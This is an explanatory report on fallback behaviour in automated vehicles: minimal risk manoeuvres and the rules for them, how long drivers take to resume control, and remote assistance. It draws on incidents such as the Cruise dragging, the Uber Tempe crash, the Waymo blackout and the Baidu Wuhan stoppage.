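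The rules differ more on where to stop. The EU requires the vehicle to stop in "the safest possible place", taking traffic and infrastructure into account, and leaves the manufacturer to decide how to rank places. UN Regulation 157 originally provided for a stop within the lane, and later amendments added lane changes.

China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, is more demanding. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on the severity of the failure. These rules are closer to Smith's proposed ranking of stopping places, and a Level 3 car that can only stop in its lane would not meet the standard. The standard applies to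 new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* notes that it is mandatory, unlike its 2024 predecessor. It excludes automated parking.

The conditions for moving again are strictest at Level 3. In China, the driver must restart the powertrain before using the system again, and UN Regulation 157 has a similar condition. In the EU, a driverless vehicle may move again once either its self-checks or an operator, on board or remote, has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Self-checks alone are a weak safeguard if the fault is in the car's ability to detect problems.

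*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's regulation in March, leaving these manoeuvre rules unchanged but adding requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. A parking car must go directly to a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage to itself. If a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left its design domain, it may continue after confirming that it is still inside. This seems a sensible way to avoid needless stops at parking speeds.

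### The UN texts and what counts as a success

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the closely related draft Regulation 185 alongside the global regulation in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July, and the draft becomes a regulation unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists a first workshop for 15 October 2026 on applying both texts.

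According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. They specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. However, GlobalAutoRegs records a May 2026 amendment that put 4 m/s² beside the fallback to this condition in a table of the global regulation.

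UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected end state of a minimal risk manoeuvre as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The choice depends on the situation and on what the system can still do.

As SAE objected before the vote, manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they also need not report conflicts that occur even though the vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. Unless another reporting duty applies, a car that stops in a motorway lane and makes ten drivers swerve would count as a success. Regulators who rely on in-service monitoring would then lack the cases they most need to judge whether manufacturers choose stopping places well.

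### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The best-documented failure of a minimal risk manoeuvre happened in San Francisco. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise filed a redacted version of Exponent's report with the state's Public Utilities Commission, attached to a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct (Cruise, 2024).

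At about 9.29 pm an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), carried her along and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres in front of it.

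Exponent calculated that a braking command sent the moment she landed would have narrowly avoided a second collision. The robotaxi sent its command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | Left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 s | Car comes to a stop |
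| 1.83 s | Car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | Car enters a degraded state because one wheel's rotation does not match the others |
| 8.8 s | Car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's reconstruction from the same reports, the car could have gone as far as 100 feet if the wheel-speed mismatch had not ended the manoeuvre.

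Two errors set the car moving. First, its collision detection used an inaccurate track of the woman's position and misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to respond to a side collision by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas the correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Second, the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car was already in the outermost lane and would have gained nothing by pulling over even after a real side collision, but the mislabelled edge led the software to reject the spot and look for another.

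The software's error was misjudging where the woman was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The software had also classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the pull-over because, after a collision, the car treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian, so better object recognition alone would not have helped.

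Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the case falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. The car chose its fallback using an incorrect model of its surroundings, and the software did not detect the error. Pulling over requires a correct lane map, the correct position of everyone nearby and clear space to move into, while staying put requires almost none of this. The wheel sensors' signal did not depend on that model, so it ended the dragging, but only about four seconds after the car moved off.

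Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, before it moves. He also thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A car should not always stay put, since it may come to rest on a railway crossing or in a motorway lane after a light scrape. But on a city street with a 25 mph limit, a minute's delay would have done very little harm.

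It is unclear whether current rules would have prevented the pull-over. After an accident, the European Commission regulation requires a driverless vehicle to aim to stop and then to aim for a minimal risk condition. It bars normal operation until a check confirms that the vehicle is safe, but a pull-over can count as part of reaching the minimal risk condition. Under the superseded Chinese standard, a system had to bring the car to a standstill when it detected a collision unless the manufacturer stated otherwise, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). The robotaxi did reach a standstill, but only for a twentieth of a second, so a useful rule would also need to specify how long the car must wait and what it must check before moving again.

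California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over and the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. The law firm found that staff played or tried to play the full video in the meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not point out what it showed. It found no evidence of intent to mislead. But Cruise commissioned both reports, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible.

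On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted in NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the car might try to pull over after some collisions when it should remain stationary, for instance when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so the corrected software never built up a long record on public roads.

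### Hazards of a stopped vehicle

San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that blocked streets and interfered with emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved so soon after an impact. Designing a car to avoid blocking the road can make the manoeuvre itself more dangerous.

A stopped car may have to move for a fire engine, or it may have to stay exactly where it is. At the Cruise collision, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. The car's own sensors can hardly settle such a question, so somebody at the scene needs a quick way to reach a person with authority over it. (The problem grows when many robotaxis stop at once.)

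After a minimal risk manoeuvre, EU rules allow an operator, on board or remote, to ask the system to drive the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed the vehicle covers 20 metres in 12 seconds, enough to clear many junctions. The limit reduces the harm a mistaken move can do but does not make the move safe, since the robotaxi dragged the woman at only about twice that speed.

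The main danger for a vehicle that stops on a fast road is being hit from behind. The risk is greater with heavy lorries because a car can slide under the trailer, where its crumple zone offers little protection. GlobalAutoRegs lists an analysis of 167 rear-end collisions on Dutch national roads from 2017 to 2024. In 40 of them a passenger car ran into the back of a lorry or its trailer, and 23 of those cars slid partly underneath. A poorly marked stop by an automated lorry could lead to similar crashes, although the figures do not cover automated lorries and are not limited to stopped ones.

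A truck driver in the US normally sets out warning devices such as reflective triangles, with the farthest about 60 metres behind the truck on a divided highway. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. In 2026 the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks stopped on a highway shoulder use cab-mounted warning beacons, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

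The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, called this a relaxation of safety standards, and the Truck Safety Coalition described it as a "hall pass". Their concern has some basis, because a triangle 60 metres back gives a driver approaching at 30 m/s two seconds' notice before reaching the truck, while a long trailer may partly hide a beacon at the front. But a beacon can start flashing before the truck has stopped, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to place it. Road trials are needed to show which one drivers notice sooner. This will matter more if Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, reaches its target of 30,000 trucks on US highways by 2030. The exemption also doesn't cover trucks that had to stop in their lane, which are in greater danger than those that reached the shoulder.

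## Handing control to a person in the vehicle

A Level 3 car that can no longer drive itself safely can issue a takeover request, a signal for the person in the driver's seat to resume control, instead of stopping at once. The request works as a fallback only if that person, who may have been watching a film for half an hour, is driving safely again before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

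### From the alert to safe driving

Suppose the car in the smoke sounds a tone and vibrates the seat. The driver looks up from a phone, puts it down, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. To choose sensibly between braking, changing lanes and carrying on, the driver then has to work out how thick the smoke is, which lane the car is in and how close the lorry behind is.

Experiments usually stop timing the takeover before all this has happened. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers generally infer that input from a steering angle above 2° or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. A driver who jerks the wheel towards a lane without checking it would meet this criterion without having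 understood the scene.

The time drivers take to touch the wheel is even less informative. Some of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. This time therefore can't show how long drivers take to understand a difficult scene.

### How long people take

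*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 82 metres in that time. The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

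| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver uses a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand (five or fewer studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

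Drivers take control more slowly when they have more time, because they first check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of a poor takeover. In some of the experiments, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering hard.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. In a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Reading made responses slower and more variable.

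The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. If drivers have ten seconds to take over, about 3% will need longer. Liang and colleagues propose looking at the "takeover buffer", the time available minus the time the driver needs. Here the buffer is six seconds for the average driver but negative for those 3%.

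The slowest reactions on real roads are probably slower than the experiments suggest. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages exclude participants who never reacted. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, so many had practice, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without a request to take over. However, only five studies used real cars, and people may react less urgently in a simulator because nothing can hurt them, which would make the measured reactions slower than real ones.

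Drowsiness is the largest gap in the evidence. Too few experiments recorded it for the meta-analysis to include it as a variable, and the figure for closed eyes comes from very few studies. The extra 1.19 seconds is manageable, but it was measured in people who responded, and a driver who is fast asleep may not respond.

### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls a request for the driver to take over a "transition demand". Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

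The car keeps driving during the demand to take over. It stops any film playing on its built-in screens but cannot stop one playing on a phone. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand started.

Ten seconds is fairly consistent with the experiments. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews. One judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and the other considered ten seconds adequate. The slowest driver in the newspaper experiment took about 25 seconds, but the situation was not urgent.

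At 30 m/s, the car covers 300 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver doesn't, braking at 4 m/s² takes another 112.5 metres, for a total of 412.5 metres. If the car instead slows at 1 m/s² while it waits, it covers 250 metres and reaches 20 m/s, then needs only 50 more metres to stop. This reduces the total to 300 metres, and a driver who does respond takes over a slower car. The regulation allows the car to slow during the ten seconds but does not normally allow it to stop.

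After a severe failure of the automated system or the vehicle, such as loss of power supply or brake failure, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, but it must still try to make a safe handover possible. The loss of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. If avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre itself, whatever the driver is doing.

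### Which alarms leave time for a person

A car travelling at 30 m/s reaches a motorway exit one kilometre ahead in 33 seconds, which gives it time to ask the driver to take over and still stop if nobody responds. If it first detects roadworks 250 metres ahead, it has only 8.3 seconds. It can still ask the driver, but it must start slowing without waiting for an answer. In smoke that limits the view to 60 metres, an obstacle may be two seconds away when it appears, so asking the driver can't help.

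A sensor can fail when there is no hazard ahead. If one radar fails and the remaining sensors can still cover the road, the car can wait ten seconds for the driver to take over. If they can't, it has to slow to a speed at which they can, or stop. A person is therefore a suitable fallback only for problems the car can handle alone for at least ten seconds.

How much a person can help also depends on what caused the alarm. A dirty camera lens doesn't affect the driver's own view of the road. In real smoke, the driver may see no further than the camera does, and a handover then adds a distracted person to an already difficult situation. If a monitor can't distinguish dirt from smoke, its alarm doesn't indicate whether a handover will help.

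Earlier requests would give people more time, but Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Frequent false requests could have the same effect, and each one also exposes the car to the risks of a handover.

### If the person does not respond

A driver who misses a transition demand, the car's request to take over, can still take control while the car brakes to a stop. Designers can shorten the delay in handing over control by having the car check beforehand whether anyone is able to respond. Under the United Nations regulation, the car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also monitor signs such as blinking, eye closure and deliberate movement, and treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have indicated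 availability in the past 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

If a driver loses consciousness, up to 30 seconds may pass before the warning, another 15 before the takeover demand and ten more before the stopping manoeuvre. At 30 m/s, the car could travel 1,650 metres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable while the system works normally. If a sensor fails during that time, the car will issue a takeover demand, but the driver cannot respond, so the car must still drive itself for the next ten seconds and then stop.

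Monitoring also has trouble detecting when a driver is awake but has not understood the situation. Before the driver can switch the system off, the car must ensure that they have control of the steering, for instance by confirming that they are holding the wheel. It does not have to check that they know why it issued the takeover demand or what is in the next lane.

Cars without an ADS can have a similar last resort. UN rules on steering equipment provide for a "risk mitigation function" that brings the car to a safe stop if the driver becomes unavailable. In 2021 the carmakers' association OICA told regulators that it knew of no crash caused by such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*.

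### The Tempe collision of 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg at 9.58 pm as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Unlike a Level 3 driver, the operator was supposed to watch the road throughout, but Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device.

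The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and could not predict her path. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, explains that each switch reset the tracking, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's lane.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, at 40 mph (64 km/h). Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because both were known to behave erratically. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also off, as it always was when the computer was driving. About 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system alerted the operator that it had begun a gradual slowdown. She grabbed the wheel, which disengaged the system.

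The warning she received was too short for a handover. Even the shortest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis was more than three times as long. She might have braked without an alert if she had been watching the road, and Uber's design depended on her doing so.

The car itself had enough time to stop. It was travelling at 40 mph and was about 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 40 metres, which left more than three seconds to classify her before it had to brake. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 21 metres away and could have stopped in 20 metres by braking at 8 m/s². With a short delay in the brakes, it would still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

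Uber had good reason to limit hard braking, since a test car that brakes hard for phantom obstacles may cause a rear-end collision. But disabling the reaction left every late detection to a person who could not act on it. Uber could have compensated with earlier alerts, gentler braking at the first sign of doubt or closer supervision. Instead, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. According to Fortune, Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim, but it is consistent with the distances.

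### Handing down to driver assistance

A Level 3 car could also hand over only part of the driving. On 3 December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted a proposal to let an automated driving system (ADS) fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would keep helping with steering and speed after the handover, but the person would be responsible for driving and would have to supervise the assistance.

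A car that keeps holding its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead could help during the first few seconds of a handover, when drivers are physically ready but may not yet understand the scene. It gives them time to look around, whereas an abrupt switch to fully manual driving requires them to steer, control their speed and assess the scene all at once.

The main danger is that the driver notices no difference. A driver who touches the wheel, feels the car still steering and goes back to watching a film has accepted responsibility for the driving but isn't paying attention to it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. It requires cars to monitor drivers for physical signs of disengagement, but acknowledges that this monitoring can't directly assess whether they are mentally engaged.

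Driver assistance may also rely on the sensor that caused the alarm. If the ADS stops driving because a camera is dirty, lane-keeping that uses the same camera is poor support for a driver who has just looked up from a phone. Switching from the ADS to driver assistance seems reasonable at a planned boundary, where all the equipment works and the driver has plenty of notice, but it is much harder to justify after a fault in equipment that both systems share.

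### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

Germany's two best-known Level 3 systems were being phased out by spring 2026. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 for the S-Class and EQS, and BMW had offered Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series since March 2024. Mercedes backed away from Level 3 when it announced the revised S-Class. BMW then dropped its system from the 7 Series facelift due in late April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Carscoops reported that Stellantis was making a similar move.

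BMW dropped its Level 3 option, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The option cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. BMWBlog noted that it did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. Customers were disappointed that these systems regularly deactivated, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that the company would return to Level 3 if there were a viable business model.

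The low speed limit made the product less useful but the handover much easier. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 200 metres during an unanswered demand and the stop at 4 m/s² that follows. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that Regulation 157 allows, it travels about 520 metres, often farther than its sensors can reliably cover. A maker that wants a more useful system therefore needs better sensors or earlier warnings, and must rely on the driver in more difficult conditions.

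Critics of conditional automation object that the car needs enough equipment to drive alone for ten seconds and then stop safely, yet the buyer still has to stay awake and ready. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) concluded that makers had managed the handover problem without solving it. A low-speed Level 3 system does let people stop watching the road in a traffic jam, where the car has time to cope if they respond slowly. The makers' withdrawal is evidence of weak demand at the price charged, not of unsafe handovers.

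BMW and Mercedes are now concentrating on "Level 2+", an advanced form of driver assistance. It removes the ten-second handover, but the driver must notice problems without relying on a warning, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to do.

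## Remote assistance for vehicles without a driver

A driverless taxi can't issue a takeover request, because nobody on board can answer it. The passengers may be children or asleep, and on many trips the car is empty. The car has to reach a safe condition with its own equipment and ask people elsewhere for help over a mobile network. A remote helper can prevent or shorten a stop, but the network may fail, perhaps in the same event that caused the trouble, so the car must be able to avoid a crash without help. Aurora makes this a safety requirement for its driverless trucks. If no assistant responds, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

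### Ways of helping from a distance

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or permission and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Technical supervision is a role in German law for a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off. In roadside recovery, somebody goes to the car and drives it away manually or tows it.

Link delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote advice. A delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, according to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, based on questions he put to seven companies in February 2026. In that time, a car travels 9 metres at 67 mph (108 km/h), but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h), the highest speed at which Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely.

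Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. An agent can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in a letter to Markey, published with Interiano's letter, that nobody had used the tool outside training.

In an ordinary request, a Waymo car might come to a junction where the traffic lights are out. It sends a question and continues to monitor the traffic. Software assigns the question to an available agent with the right certification, who looks at the scene, answers and becomes available for other requests. The automated driving system (ADS) then checks the answer against current sensor data and may follow the advice, wait or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves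 before an agent answers.

If the connection becomes unstable, the car looks for a place to pull over, as in any other minimal risk manoeuvre. Waymo also designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. This response doesn't depend on the connection, but it omits the short wait for remote staff that Koopman recommended after the Cruise collision. Such a wait would need a time limit in case the connection is down.

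### Where Waymo's staffing and delay figures come from

The published figures for Waymo's remote staff come from the company itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Waymo's letter to Markey repeated these figures and added that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) took its figures from the same letter, so it does not confirm them independently. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025. By Waymo's description, the audit covered training and daily practice and checked that agents were assisting the vehicles, not driving them remotely. An audit of that scope does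 not test whether 70 agents are enough when unusually many vehicles need help.

Waymo puts the median one-way delay in transmitting a message at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. It describes the average time from request to answer, which includes the agent's thinking, as "a matter of seconds". Waymo gave no worst case for either, and worst cases can be much longer than typical ones. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500.

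Markey's office argues that Waymo's figures undermine the company's claim that physical distance matters little. The extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the seconds a person needs to look at a picture and reply. For a car waiting at a junction, it matters more how long an answer takes when hundreds of other cars are also waiting.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Take an invented fleet of 800 cars, each of which requests help once an hour. The operator has ten agents, who spend 30 seconds on each request. If $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour, $s$ the handling time in hours and $c$ the number of agents, the agents can handle $c/s$ requests an hour and are busy for a share

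$$\rho = \frac{\lambda s}{c}$$

of their time. Here the capacity is 1,200 requests an hour, and 800 requests keep the agents busy two-thirds of the time. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives a 17% chance that a request has to wait. The average wait over all requests is 1.6 seconds.

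If a power cut made each car request help ten times as often, the fleet would produce 8,000 requests an hour. The agents would still handle 1,200, so the backlog would at first grow by about 113 requests a minute.

If every car stands still until an agent answers, the backlog eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each moving car sends ten requests an hour, so 120 moving cars are enough to keep all ten agents busy. The other 680 stand in the street, each waiting about 34 minutes per request. About 550 cars stop within ten minutes.

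The operator would need 67 agents, working without a pause, to keep up with 8,000 requests an hour. Alternatively, the ten agents could cope again if the cars settled nine questions in ten by themselves. Cars that leave the traffic lane before they ask would also do much less harm while they wait. (An attacker might set off such a surge on purpose.)

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

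A power failure on a Saturday before Christmas cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At one point it affected 130,000 customers, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police had to direct traffic by hand. The city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

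Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, then a backlog, and Waymo acknowledged that the late answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

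The 7,000 crossings alone can't explain the backlog. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, less than an hour for each of the 70 agents Waymo reported two months later. The requests may have come in a short burst or taken much longer to answer. The count also leaves out junctions where a car got stuck.

A poor connection may have contributed to the late answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, whereas Waymo's account attributes the delay to the backlog. If the network did contribute, this was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent channels. The same outage would have darkened the traffic signals and weakened the link to the people who could advise on them.

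Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. In his analysis for Stanford CIS, Smith pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car separately. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may release the third car in a row while the first is still waiting.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for emergency crews. Having the cars ask less often is the right approach to this kind of overload, and probably helps more than adding a few agents would. But an earthquake might also leave rubble, closed bridges and damaged phone masts,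 and information about power cuts would not help the cars deal with those. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman said that regulators would be derelict if they did not now require some proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, China, at 8.57 pm, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some stopped in fast lanes. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*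 (2026).

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Gioino (2026) reported that some were stuck for up to two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays one passenger's account. The screen displayed a message to keep his seat belt on and wait for staff, who were due within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so he pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and let him get out.

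Police called it a system failure in their preliminary account. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, states that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. It names no source, but the explanation fits what the agent told the passenger. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu still had not.

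If the cars did stop because they lost the link, more agents would not have helped, since the cars could not have reached them. Each car would have followed its rule for a lost connection, and together they blocked the city's main roads. A rule that is tolerable for one car in a patch of bad reception can be dangerous when a shared server fails. (Drones face a similar choice when they lose their link, but hovering in place uses up their battery.)

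Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April. It resumed issuing them in some cities after an industry-wide safety review that ended in late June. Passengers could book rides in some of Wuhan's outer districts from August. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed on 16 June, requires the ADS to choose a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

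### When the assistant is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

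The car had safely stopped for the bus, but the remote assistant overrode the stop. Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, since the agent was in the United States and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A person who looks at a picture for only a few seconds, and may have just seen other drivers pass the bus, can misjudge the situation.

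Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path through a cyclist the car has detected. It is much less plausible when the car requests help identifying an object, because its own perception is then in doubt and the ADS has little information with which to contradict the agent's answer.

One remedy is for the operator to require a second agent to confirm every "no". A wrong "no" may send the car past children crossing the road, while a "yes" only keeps it waiting, perhaps for a minute. If each agent errs once in a hundred such cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in ten thousand. In practice both look at the same images, so the gain would be smaller, and the second check would add to the workload that overwhelmed the agents in San Francisco.

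Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses without any known error by an assistant. Texas officials reported at least 19 cases before the company recalled its vehicles in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Another followed on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). It is unknown how often assistants cause or worsen an incident. Markey asked the companies to list every such event, but Waymo withheld the information as confidential.

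### Rescue by police and firefighters

When neither the car nor a remote assistant can clear the road, someone has to go there. Waymo has a team that works with police and arranges towing, but the police or fire brigade are often closer. In Wuhan, traffic police got stranded passengers off an elevated road. If two officers spent 20 minutes on each of 100 stopped cars during an emergency, the operator's failure would take about 67 hours of police time.

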